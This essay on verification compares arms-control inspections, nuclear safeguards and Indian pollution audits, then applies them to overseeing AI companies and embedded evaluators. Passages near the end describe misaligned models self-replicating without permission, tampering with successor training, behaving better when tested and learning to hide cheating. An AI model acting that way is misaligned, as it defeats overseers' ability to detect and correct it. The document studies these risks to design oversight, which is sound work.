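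Each side then destroyed its missiles while inspectors from the other side watched. Roland Lajoie, the American general who ran the inspection agency, led a team to a Soviet test range to see an SS-20 destroyed. Lajoie recalled in *The INF Treaty* that several of his inspectors sheltered from a sudden rainstorm inside the missile's canister. By the end of May 1991 the Soviet Union had eliminated 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, a total of 2,692. Inspectors could then visit each former base to confirm that it had closed, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Closeout Inspections*.

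A government could still have moved missiles back into an old base, so the treaty also allowed inspections at short notice. A team would fly to an agreed airport, such as Moscow, and only then name the site it would inspect. The hosts had nine hours to take the team there, and the team had 24 hours to look around. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Short-Notice Inspections* gives each side's quota as 20 inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and ten a year for another five, or 185 in all.

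These visits covered only sites on the lists, so they could not rule out a secret base elsewhere. The lists also omitted some SS-23 missiles, a banned type, that the Soviet Union had supplied to East Germany before the treaty. East Germany revealed in 1990 that it had them.

The hardest place to check was the missile factory at Votkinsk, near the Ural Mountains. It had assembled the SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railway cars. Up to 30 American inspectors lived outside the factory and watched its gates day and night for years, but they could not go in.

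Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors could stop any railway car big enough to hold a banned missile and use X-rays to measure what was inside. This let them distinguish the banned SS-20, whose second stage was 2.87 metres long, from the permitted SS-25, whose second stage was 3.07 metres long. They could also have a canister opened eight times a year. Soviet inspectors similarly monitored a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made motors for American Pershing II missiles, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*.

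Inspectors also had to tell the same two missiles apart at bases, where an SS-25 canister might have hidden an SS-20. The SS-20 carried three nuclear warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so they gave off different patterns of neutrons. American inspectors took readings from outside the canister and compared them with readings from missiles they had already identified. If the results differed by more than 50%, the Soviets had to open the canister. The inspectors could also choose one canister at random and have it opened anyway. This let them tell one warhead from three without learning how Soviet engineers had built the warheads.

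Over 13 years, the United States made 540 inspections under the INF Treaty and the Soviet Union and its successor states made 311, according to an American ambassador's speech in International Information Programs' *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001). The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) gives the United States 851 and the other side 540, but 851 is the sum of the ambassador's two figures, so the fact sheet probably mislabels the total as the American count. Early American plans for inspections allowed for up to 400 staff and more than $120 million a year.

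Some people doubted that the inspections were worthwhile. *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, a 1988 Los Angeles Times opinion article, argued that the treaty included them for political reasons, because years of accusations had persuaded the American public that only inspectors could stop Soviet cheating. The argument has some merit, since satellites could already find and watch missile bases, but satellites could not show whether a closed canister held an SS-20 or an SS-25.

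### How the INF Treaty ended

The inspections ended on 31 May 2001, as the treaty provided, although the ban was permanent. From then on, each government had to rely on its own intelligence to know whether the other was complying. The Arms Control Association's *Officials Mark End of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001) reported that officials at a ceremony in Moscow were confident that later agreements would draw on the inspection experience.

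In 2014 the United States formally accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and made its own accusations, chiefly that American launchers in Romania, built for missile defence, could also fire banned missiles. An opinion article in The Moscow Times (2018) suggested that each side let the other's experts examine the disputed equipment. Russia displayed the launcher and canister for its missile in January 2019, but American officials stayed away, saying that a display could not show how far the missile flew. The United States withdrew that August, which ended the treaty.

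Continuing the inspections for more years might not have saved the INF Treaty. American officials accused Russia of violating it with a cruise missile, but the short-notice visits covered only sites connected with the old missiles, and the inspectors at Votkinsk were watching a ballistic missile factory. The accusation was based on flight tests, which inspectors at a factory gate would not have seen. Regular visits would at least have given the two governments a familiar way to examine each other's complaints before they gave up on the treaty.

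### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force three years later. Its members promised never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but the convention created no inspectorate. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made medicines and vaccines. Biopreparat and military laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox.

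Leading scientists had argued for this. One of the most important was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a molecular biologist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, who told the country's leaders that genetic engineering could produce new weapons. He also wanted money for Soviet biology, which had fallen far behind after Stalin's government suppressed genetics. Biologists in the West were discussing the safety of the same techniques at Asilomar at about the same time.

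Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head, had trained as a doctor and knew that the work went against his oath. President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, but Alibek later said he had believed that the United States had a secret one and that his country needed its own to defend itself. He changed his mind after visiting American sites with a Soviet delegation in December 1991, and he emigrated to the United States the next year. If Soviet scientists had been able to make such visits in the 1970s, some might have lost their main justification much earlier.

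In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. American intelligence suspected an accident at a military laboratory in the city, but nobody from outside could investigate. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned against biological weapons for years, discussed the outbreak with Soviet doctors in the 1980s and found the meat explanation plausible.

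Meselson finally reached Sverdlovsk in 1992, after the Soviet Union had broken up and President Boris Yeltsin had admitted that the military was responsible. His team interviewed families and worked out where the victims had been during the day on Monday 2 April 1979. Most had been in a narrow strip of the city downwind of the laboratory, and farm animals had died in villages farther along the same line. A cloud of anthrax spores could explain that pattern, but infected meat could not. Meselson had been just as expert and honest in the 1980s, but he had relied on what Soviet officials and doctors chose to tell him.

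Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in 1989. British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and saw equipment that was hard to explain as medical research, though their hosts denied any weapons work. In 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites, but the arrangement broke down within a few years, and Western inspectors never entered Russia's main military laboratories.

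Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations, routine visits and investigations of suspicious sites. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the talks collapsed. American officials said the protocol would not catch cheats and might expose the secrets of drug companies and American biodefense programs.

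Their first objection was serious. The same fermentation tank can make a vaccine one month and anthrax the next, and a country that destroys its stocks can grow new ones from a tiny sample. Inspectors could hardly expect to find one small laboratory. But Biopreparat had dozens of sites, including a factory in Kazakhstan with far more capacity than its official products needed. Regular visits would have forced the Soviet Union to hide or shrink a programme of that size, even if they could not have proved that it had stopped.

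### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Nuclear inspectors had the opposite problem, since they visited regularly but looked in too few places. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check. For its first two decades this check was mostly a kind of bookkeeping. At each declared plant, inspectors worked out how much nuclear material was missing:

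material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and sends away 30, it should have 110 left. If inspectors find 102, then 8 kilograms are missing, the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. Measurements are never exact, so a small difference may mean nothing. Inspectors also put seals on containers and left cameras running between visits.

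The sum can be correct even when a country has a secret bomb programme, because it includes only material the country has declared. Iraq took advantage of this at Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research centre, near Baghdad. Inspectors went there about twice a year to check the reactor fuel, while Iraqi scientists were learning how to enrich uranium for a weapon in buildings on the site that the inspectors did not visit. In November 1990, a few months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, inspectors checked the declared fuel again and found none missing.

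After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. That June, a team near Fallujah photographed lorries taking away large machines for enriching uranium while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. The United States had used the same type of machine in making the Hiroshima bomb. Thousands of people had worked on Iraq's programme.

Some of Iraq's scientists had been unwilling. Hussain al-Shahristani refused to work on a bomb and spent more than a decade in prison. Jafar Dhia Jafar, a physicist, protested against al-Shahristani's arrest and was himself locked up for many months. After his release, he led the work on enriching uranium. Nobody could have relied on scientists' consciences, however strong, under such coercion.

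In 1997 the IAEA approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that countries can add to their existing ones. It gave inspectors several things they had lacked in Iraq:

- **More information.** Countries have to report on uranium mines, the manufacture of enrichment equipment, and related research, even where no nuclear material is present.
- **Wider access.** Inspectors can ask to enter any building on a nuclear site, usually at 24 hours' notice and sometimes at two. They can also ask to see other places if something in a country's reports does not add up.
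- **Environmental samples.** Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth and send it to a laboratory. A few specks of dust can reveal that somebody has enriched uranium nearby, and by how much.
- **Protection for secrets.** A country can cover up sensitive equipment or limit where inspectors walk, provided they can still answer the question they came with.

More than 140 countries apply the IAEA's Additional Protocol, but joining is voluntary. Iran signed it in 2003, never ratified it, and stopped applying it in 2021. A government with something to hide can stay under the older, weaker rules, although its refusal gives others a reason to scrutinize it more closely.

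### What made checking work

The INF Treaty was easier to verify than the other agreements because inspectors could count missiles, which are large, take years to develop and have no civilian use. The limit of zero also helped. If each side had been allowed 500 missiles, an inspector who found one would have had to work out whether it put that side over the limit. Inspectors can't count bacteria in the same way. Hatz (2025) notes in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that critics of comparing AI to nuclear weapons raise a similar difficulty, since AI is digital and hard to detect.

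Even when there is something to count, inspectors need access to sites a country has not declared and some idea of where to look. Satellites can help, but in the Soviet Union and Iraq some of the best leads came from people who had worked on the weapons programmes. Pasechnik told the British about Biopreparat, and an Iraqi defector told American officials about the uranium machines shortly before inspectors photographed them. Such tips are much more useful when inspectors have the right to follow them up.

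Governments will refuse the right to inspect if they think inspectors will learn too much, so inspections that require access to everything are much harder to accept. Fear of spying made the Soviet Union reluctant to accept inspections in the 1950s, and the United States gave a similar reason for rejecting the biological weapons protocol in 2001. The neutron readings and X-rays taken under the INF Treaty helped because inspectors could use them to settle one narrow question while learning little else.

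Finally, somebody has to act on what inspectors find. In 1992 the IAEA analysed samples from North Korea and concluded that the country had produced plutonium more often than it had admitted. The agency asked to see two more sites, and North Korea refused. A deal with the United States froze its known plutonium production for some years, but in 2003 North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and three years later it tested a bomb. The inspectors had caught the discrepancy early, but other governments never found a penalty or reward sufficient to stop North Korea. Mathematics can partly determine how often inspectors need to visit to deter cheating, but even constant visits will not deter a government that expects to go unpunished.

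Governments can also ignore inspections that find no violation. Inspectors who returned to Iraq in late 2002 found no sign that it had restarted its nuclear programme, and the head of the IAEA reported this to the Security Council on 7 March 2003. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. American investigators then searched the country for more than a year and confirmed the inspectors' finding. A country that expects the same treatment whether or not it complies has little reason to let inspectors in.

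## How much checking is enough, and who checks the inspectors?

Whether checking is enough depends on how often inspectors visit, how much they notice and what happens to violators they catch. More visits alone would not have stopped North Korea, which faced no penalty large enough to deter it, or Iraq, where inspectors looked in the wrong buildings.

### When cheating stops paying

Suppose an AI company has promised to run a long safety test before every release, and skipping the test would save it $10 million, a gain we call g. If inspectors find out, the company has to run the test after all, so it loses the saving and pays a penalty, f. Inspectors examine any given release with probability p, and when they do, they notice a skipped test with probability d. Their chance of catching the company is therefore pd.

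On average, skipping the test earns the company

(1 − pd)g − pd·f

Keeping the promise earns nothing extra, so cheating stops paying when this sum falls below zero. Rearranging gives

pd > g / (g + f)

With a penalty of $30 million, the right-hand side is 10/40, or 0.25. If inspectors notice half of the skipped tests in the releases they examine, they have to examine more than half of all releases to deter violations. With a penalty of only $2 million, the right-hand side rises to 10/12, or 0.83, which the same inspectors could not reach even by examining every release.

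| Gain ($ million) | Penalty ($ million) | Chance of detection needed | Releases to inspect if d = 0.5 | Releases to inspect if d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 0.25 | 50% | 28% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 100% | 56% |
| 10 | 2 | 0.83 | Impossible | 93% |
| 100 | 30 | 0.77 | Impossible | 85% |

In the last row, the penalty is still $30 million, but the company stands to gain ten times as much. A fixed fine that deters companies today may stop deterring them as the rewards for reaching the market first increase. With no penalty at all, the threshold is 1, so a violator has nothing to lose by trying, even if inspectors catch every violation.

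The formula rests on several assumptions, and most of them make deterrence look easier than it is:

- The company judges the odds correctly. Managers who think they are too clever to get caught will cheat even when it doesn't pay.
- It cannot predict inspections. If it can, it will run the test when inspectors are coming and skip it otherwise, much as Volkswagen's cars behaved well only during official tests.
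- It loses the gain when inspectors catch it. If it keeps the gain, perhaps because it has already beaten a rival to market, the threshold rises to g/f. With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 30, that is 0.33 instead of 0.25.
- The penalty always follows. If a regulator imposes the $30 million penalty only half the time, it deters no better than a certain penalty of $15 million, and the threshold rises to 0.40.
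- Inspectors never accuse an honest company. If they wrongly accuse 5% of the honest companies they inspect, honesty becomes risky too. In the table's first row, inspectors who notice half of all violations would then have to examine 54% of releases instead of 50%.

Even when the formula holds, inspectors may miss most violations. A 25% chance of detection can deter a company that weighs the risks, but a company that cheats anyway will escape detection up to three times in four. Society can tolerate that if each skipped test does limited harm. If a violation could lead to a catastrophe, nobody may be able to collect the fine afterwards, so inspectors need a high chance of catching it in time.

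If inspectors deter all cheating, they find no violations, and after a few years their work looks like a waste of money. Once the government cuts inspections below the level that deters cheating, the incentive to cheat returns. Governments therefore need to commit to a rate of inspection in advance and not judge inspectors by how many violations they find.

### What a clean report is worth

When an inspector finds nothing, the company may be honest or the inspector may have missed a violation. The less often inspectors miss violations, the more a clean report should reassure the public.

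Suppose 200 of 1,000 companies are breaking their promises, and an inspector detects 60% of violators and wrongly accuses 5% of honest companies. The inspector would give clean reports to 80 violators and 760 honest companies. About 9.5% of the companies with clean reports would therefore be violators, roughly half the 20% rate among all companies.

A weaker inspector detects only 10% of violators and has the same false-alarm rate. This inspector gives clean reports to 180 violators and 760 honest companies, so a company with a clean report still has about a 19% chance of being a violator. The two inspectors' clean reports may look identical, so a reader cannot interpret either one without knowing how often the inspector detects actual violations.

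The strong inspector's accusations are also more accurate. It accuses 120 violators and 40 honest companies, so three in four of its accusations are correct. The weak inspector accuses 20 violators and 40 honest companies, so only one in three is correct. Weak inspection is therefore unfair to honest companies as well as ineffective against dishonest ones.

A second clean report from the strong inspector would lower the chance of a violation to about 4%, but only if the second inspection could catch what the first missed. Repeating a check adds little when the violation is somewhere the check never reaches, as in Iraq.

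### Auditors who worked for the polluters

People seldom know how often an inspector misses violations, because nobody rechecks the inspector's work. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) rechecked the work of pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat for *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, Gujarat had required industrial plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. Auditors visited each plant in three seasons, measured pollution in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sent the results to the state regulator.

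Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, and some people in the business said a report could cost as little as 10,000 ($200). Proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking them. The regulator thought the reports were useless and barely reviewed them. Industry then went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator never followed up on them.

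Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. They chose about half of the plants at random and changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly and make a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
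4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the colleges' received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Those auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for soot and similar particles in chimney gases, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with only 19% of the colleges' readings. The auditors may have preferred such figures because very low readings were more likely to attract attention.

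The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The figures below cover all the pollutants and depend on the colleges' readings being correct.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, according to the colleges | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings over the limit, according to the auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Chance that a reading reported as clean was over the limit | At least 34% | At least 8% |

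The last row follows from the other two if auditors never reported a clean reading as dirty. If they sometimes did, clean reports were even less informative. Under the old system, a clean report lowered the estimated chance of a violation from 44% to 34% at best, and for soot from 59% to 56% at best.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, auditors were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit under the new system. The difference was therefore not simply due to honest auditors moving to the new system. The firms' competence had not changed, and there is no reason to think their characters had, but they could now report a violation without losing a customer.

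Average pollution at plants under the new system fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. That estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated drop was between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The dirtiest plants accounted for the improvement. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in under 10% of cases when pollution was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases when it was over ten times the limit. In the inspection formula, the new system raised d for every plant, but f was large only for the worst polluters.

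### Checking the checkers

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Auditors' pollution readings jumped at the start of the second year, just when accuracy began to affect their pay, which suggests that the incentive mattered, but the researchers had not randomised the timing. They also expected each part to depend on the others. Without re-checks, an auditor could take a higher fee without reporting more accurately, and even with re-checks, an auditor who needs plants to hire them still has a reason to be lenient.

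Gujarat had already tried some of the usual remedies. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose certification. These rules had not kept auditors honest. A new auditor wanted customers as much as the old one did, and without re-checks, auditors had little reason to fear being caught.

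A second inspector who checks the first may also need checking. The colleges that repeated the auditors' readings might have faked their own, and Duflo and colleagues warn that they could eventually start colluding with the auditors. But the chain of inspectors can end if each one has less reason to lie than the one before. The colleges had less reason because they audited a different class of plant, so the plants in the experiment could never become their customers. They repeated only a fifth of the readings, which kept the cost down. The researchers tentatively estimate that the whole reform cost $1,300 per plant, including cleaner equipment, and that the benefits of lower pollution were worth $7,300 per plant.

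Arms control solved the problem differently, by using inspectors from the rival government. An American inspector at a Soviet missile base had no reason to be lenient, although he might have had a reason to exaggerate. The photographs shared under the INF Treaty helped guard against exaggeration.

Another way to check inspectors is to test them directly. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal in which an employer secretly changes what a monitor should find and sees whether the monitor reports the change. A company or regulator could similarly plant a known flaw in an AI model and count how many evaluation teams find it. That would give an estimate of d, which readers need to interpret a clean report. The estimate would be too high if the planted flaws were easier to find than real ones.

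### Control that makes people less willing

Better inspection could still do harm if it offends people who would have behaved well and leads them to do less. Economists have run laboratory experiments on an idea close to Baier's worry that trust may not survive inspection.

Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, paired participants in a game. One, the agent, had 120 units of money and could give any number to the other, the principal, who received double the amount. Before the agent decided, the principal could impose a small minimum gift. Most agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum, even though it would have raised gifts from agents who cared only about money. Many of those who gave less said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust. In a version with 72 agents, the average gift was 23 units without the minimum and 17.5 with it.

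Later experiments found the same resentment but less damage. *Hidden costs of control* (Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner, 2011) repeated the game four times with 476 people. Some agents again gave less under control, but usually not enough to cancel the benefit of making selfish agents give something. In a further version, 228 people received a flat fee whatever they chose, and the effect of resentment outweighed that benefit. People may therefore object to control more strongly when their choices cost them nothing, which is a reason for caution about surveys in which professionals predict that audits will demoralise them.

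How the principal introduces control also matters. *Procedural Fairness and the Cost of Control* (Kessler and Leider, 2014) compared three ways of imposing a minimum of 4 units. In the first, the principal imposed it on the agent. In the second, one player chose the minimum before either knew who would be the agent, so that player might be bound by it. In the third, both players had to agree to the minimum before learning their roles. Agents held back effort only when the principal imposed the minimum on them alone, and control worked best when both players had agreed to it. Even one-sided control left principals worse off only when the minimum was too low to get much from selfish agents and agents would have given generously without it.

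These results seem to favour outside inspectors, who have no personal relationship with the agent to spoil. Burdin, Halliday and Landini (2018), in *The hidden benefits of abstaining from control*, tested this by letting a neutral third person, who gained nothing from the gift, decide whether to impose the minimum. Far fewer agents then reduced their gifts in response to control. However, agents gave about the same under control whoever imposed it, and they gave more without control when the principal had chosen to trust them than when the outsider had left them free. They seemed to be rewarding trust more than punishing distrust, so Burdin and colleagues suggest that employers keep the power to control but refrain from using it, instead of handing it to a consultancy or government.

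This is a serious argument for trusting staff at a small firm where the manager knows them, but a weak one for leaving AI companies unchecked. In the experiment, principals who trusted their agents did only about as well as those who controlled them. The stakes were also small, and agents could not hide what they had given, whereas verification is mostly for cases in which people can hide what they have done. At the plants in Gujarat, auditors showed little voluntary honesty under the old system, so there was little for control to destroy.

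The experiments are more relevant to work that nobody can fully specify. A rule can require a safety team to run ten tests, but it can hardly require the curiosity to invent new ones. If managers or inspectors treat the ten tests as all that matters, a conscientious researcher may stop looking for other problems. Inspectors can reduce this risk by asking what the team looked for beyond the required tests and what it found.

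### When checking supports trust

People accept checks more easily when everyone in the same position faces them, as both governments did under the INF Treaty and medical researchers did with trial registration. An AI company cannot inspect the public in return, but the same rules can apply to its rivals, and inspectors can let others re-check their work.

It also helps if people expect to be checked. The auditors in Gujarat knew that colleges would repeat about one reading in five, but not which readings. When the rate of inspection is announced in advance, a visit does not imply suspicion, as it would if inspectors came only after a rumour.

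Honest companies benefit from a check only if it distinguishes them from dishonest ones. A clean report from the strong inspector does this fairly well, but one from the weak inspector leaves an honest company almost as suspect as before, so the company has put up with the intrusion for little benefit.

Very thorough checking replaces trust instead of building it. If inspectors examined every release and any violation would ruin the company, honest and dishonest managers would both comply, and the public could not tell which kind was in charge. That is acceptable while the inspectors stay and can see everything important. But compliance under such close inspection is poor evidence of how the company would behave if the inspectors left, or of how it already behaves where they cannot look.

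### Designing an inspection system

The party under inspection should not choose the inspector or be able to withhold the fee. Industry can still pay, as long as the money goes into a common fund first. Duflo and colleagues knew of no audit market that worked this way, and thought all of them had a conflict of interest. They cited research comparing a credit rating agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings diverged further when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. AI evaluation has a similar problem because the companies often select the evaluators.

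Rotation can stop an inspector from growing too close to one company, but someone other than the company has to choose the replacement. Rotation also has a drawback when inspectors need a long time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may be better for complex financial audits. The same probably applies to frontier AI, where an evaluator who leaves after a few weeks may only just have learned where to look.

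A separate body should repeat a random sample of inspections, without announcing in advance which ones. Everyone should know how large the sample is, because re-checks that inspectors don't know about can expose false reports but cannot deter them. The results should affect the inspectors' pay or future work. They should also be public, so that readers can judge how much to trust a clean report.

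Finally, companies and inspectors need to know the penalty in advance and believe that someone will impose it. The penalty should rise with the gain from cheating, or it will deter less as the market grows. It should also vary with the severity of the violation. A regulator that can only shut a company down may hesitate to do so for anything short of a disaster, and companies will then expect no punishment for smaller violations.

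## Can outside evaluators inside AI companies provide a real check?

The pollution auditors in Gujarat could enter the factories they audited, but outside evaluators of AI have mostly tested finished models from outside the company, without seeing how it trained them or what its staff did with them before release. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting a few outside assessors as embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with continuing access to its systems.

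### What testing a finished model misses

Under the older arrangement, an outside group typically received a model shortly before its release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's terms at the time. By default, testers got versions meant for the public, though some also read a model's chain of thought or tested it with its safeguards removed. They needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing, and the terms of their contract were confidential. OpenAI offered to pay every tester and said payment never depended on the results.

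These arrangements did some good. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI asked outsiders to review its experiments on how dangerous a malicious user could make the model by retraining it. OpenAI changed the experiments in response to some of their suggestions and published its reasons for rejecting the others.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, thinks testing finished models is no longer enough. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a company may use a model internally long before releasing it. During that time, a misaligned model might run copies of itself without permission or tamper with the training of its successor. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during development, so no test of a final version could have caught them in time.

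Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures. The same model is more dangerous in a company whose monitors cover only some of its uses, or whose staff ignore alarms. An evaluator with access only to the model cannot detect either problem. The model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

Apollo Research therefore wants outsiders to examine how a company trains its models. Its *All Science Papers* includes a proposal for "training-run assessments", in which evaluators look at earlier versions of a model, the tasks and rewards it trained on, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Suppose a model starts cheating halfway through training and the developer penalises it until the cheating disappears. The finished model looks honest, but it may only have learned to hide the cheating. An evaluator who can compare the earlier versions has a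 better chance of telling whether the model stopped cheating or learned to hide it.

### What an audit would let the public believe

Eight months before Apollo's article, Brundage and colleagues proposed audits of whole companies. Their auditors would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse of a system, unintended behaviour by the system, theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would interview staff and examine training processes and records of how the company allocates computing power and makes decisions.

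Auditors take more on trust in some audits than in others, so Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show readers how much confidence a finding deserves.

| Level | How the auditors work | What a clean report justifies believing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | They rely heavily on information from the company | A particular system has the properties they describe, if the company was truthful |
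| 2 | They see more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements | The auditors also found no serious problem in how the company as a whole manages risk, though it may have misled them |
| 3 | They take still less for granted and examine all the relevant systems and processes | The same with more confidence, but deception is still possible |
| 4 | They can test for deception by the company itself | The company did not deceive them about anything important |

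Brundage and colleagues considered Level 1 the best anyone was doing in January 2026. They recommended it as a starting point for frontier AI in general and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Even if every leading company reached Level 2, the public would still depend partly on those companies' honesty.

A finding can also go out of date within days, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues want each report to list the assumptions behind its conclusions, so that the conclusions lapse if the assumptions stop holding. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. Some contributors to the proposal worked at METR, Apollo Research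 and Transluce, which would all have more work if companies adopted it.

### Amodei's plan

In his September essay, Amodei argued that companies should slow the rate at which they make AI more capable, so that work on preventing risks could keep up. A promise to slow down is hard to check from outside. A company could announce a slowdown, keep training at full speed and use the results internally for months before anyone else saw them.

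Amodei therefore proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would confirm that the company was following its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. He compared this to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals. Karpf noted that Altman and Musk responded favourably to the plan.

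On 30 November, Amodei (2026) published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with five principles for AI legislation and a list of voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards them. He argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, including whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Amodei also warned that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves.

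Toner and McCauley had reached the same conclusion two years earlier, after losing their seats on OpenAI's board. That conclusion carries more weight from the head of a company that such laws would restrict, though an established company may also cope with new rules more easily than its smaller rivals. American legislation had largely stalled under the Republicans, but Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress in January, and their leaders had called for a bill. Until one passes, evaluators can work inside these companies only with the companies' consent.

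### Two companies, two sets of terms

Anthropic announced its arrangement with outside evaluators on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Instead, evaluators see the confidential material and tell the public their conclusions. Six METR employees received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and Accenture, a consultancy, and is in early talks with several other evaluators, including Hugging Face.

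OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which introduces four pilot projects. Apollo Research is looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' controls. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will judge the quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will help monitor and debug training.

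| | METR at Anthropic | The pilots at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR staff | Four organisations, including six people from Apollo |
| Length | Ongoing | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Access | "Employee-like", though Anthropic could decline individual requests in METR's first assessment | Selected models, records and staff for each project |
| Conversations with staff | About fifteen interviews in the first assessment | Apollo can publish what staff say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
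| Payment | None, but free use of Anthropic's models | None for Transluce, but OpenAI covers its computing costs |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it, and METR can say whether it affected the findings | OpenAI can request it, and Apollo and Transluce can say whether it affected theirs |
| Delay | METR published its first assessment a week after finishing the work | OpenAI can ask assessors to wait before publishing |
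| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto | Assessors write their own reports, but Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Both schemes give evaluators more freedom than OpenAI's 2025 terms. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. Apollo says OpenAI is not allowed to ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

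The OpenAI projects are much narrower, however. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce may use at least one model that OpenAI keeps for internal use, but it cannot publish what it finds there, even though embedded evaluation seemed necessary because of such models. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can press management to act, but the public will not see them.

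OpenAI's rule on conversations with staff also limits what Apollo can report. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers switched off a monitor for a week to save time. If the logs show that the monitor was off, Apollo can report it. But pressure from managers often leaves no log, and then Apollo needs OpenAI to confirm what the engineer said. The rule is legitimate because employees can be mistaken or repeat gossip, but it gives OpenAI a say over the evidence that would best show whether its researchers are free to act on their concerns. OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over confidential information only weeks before, so its staff may be cautious about talking to Apollo.

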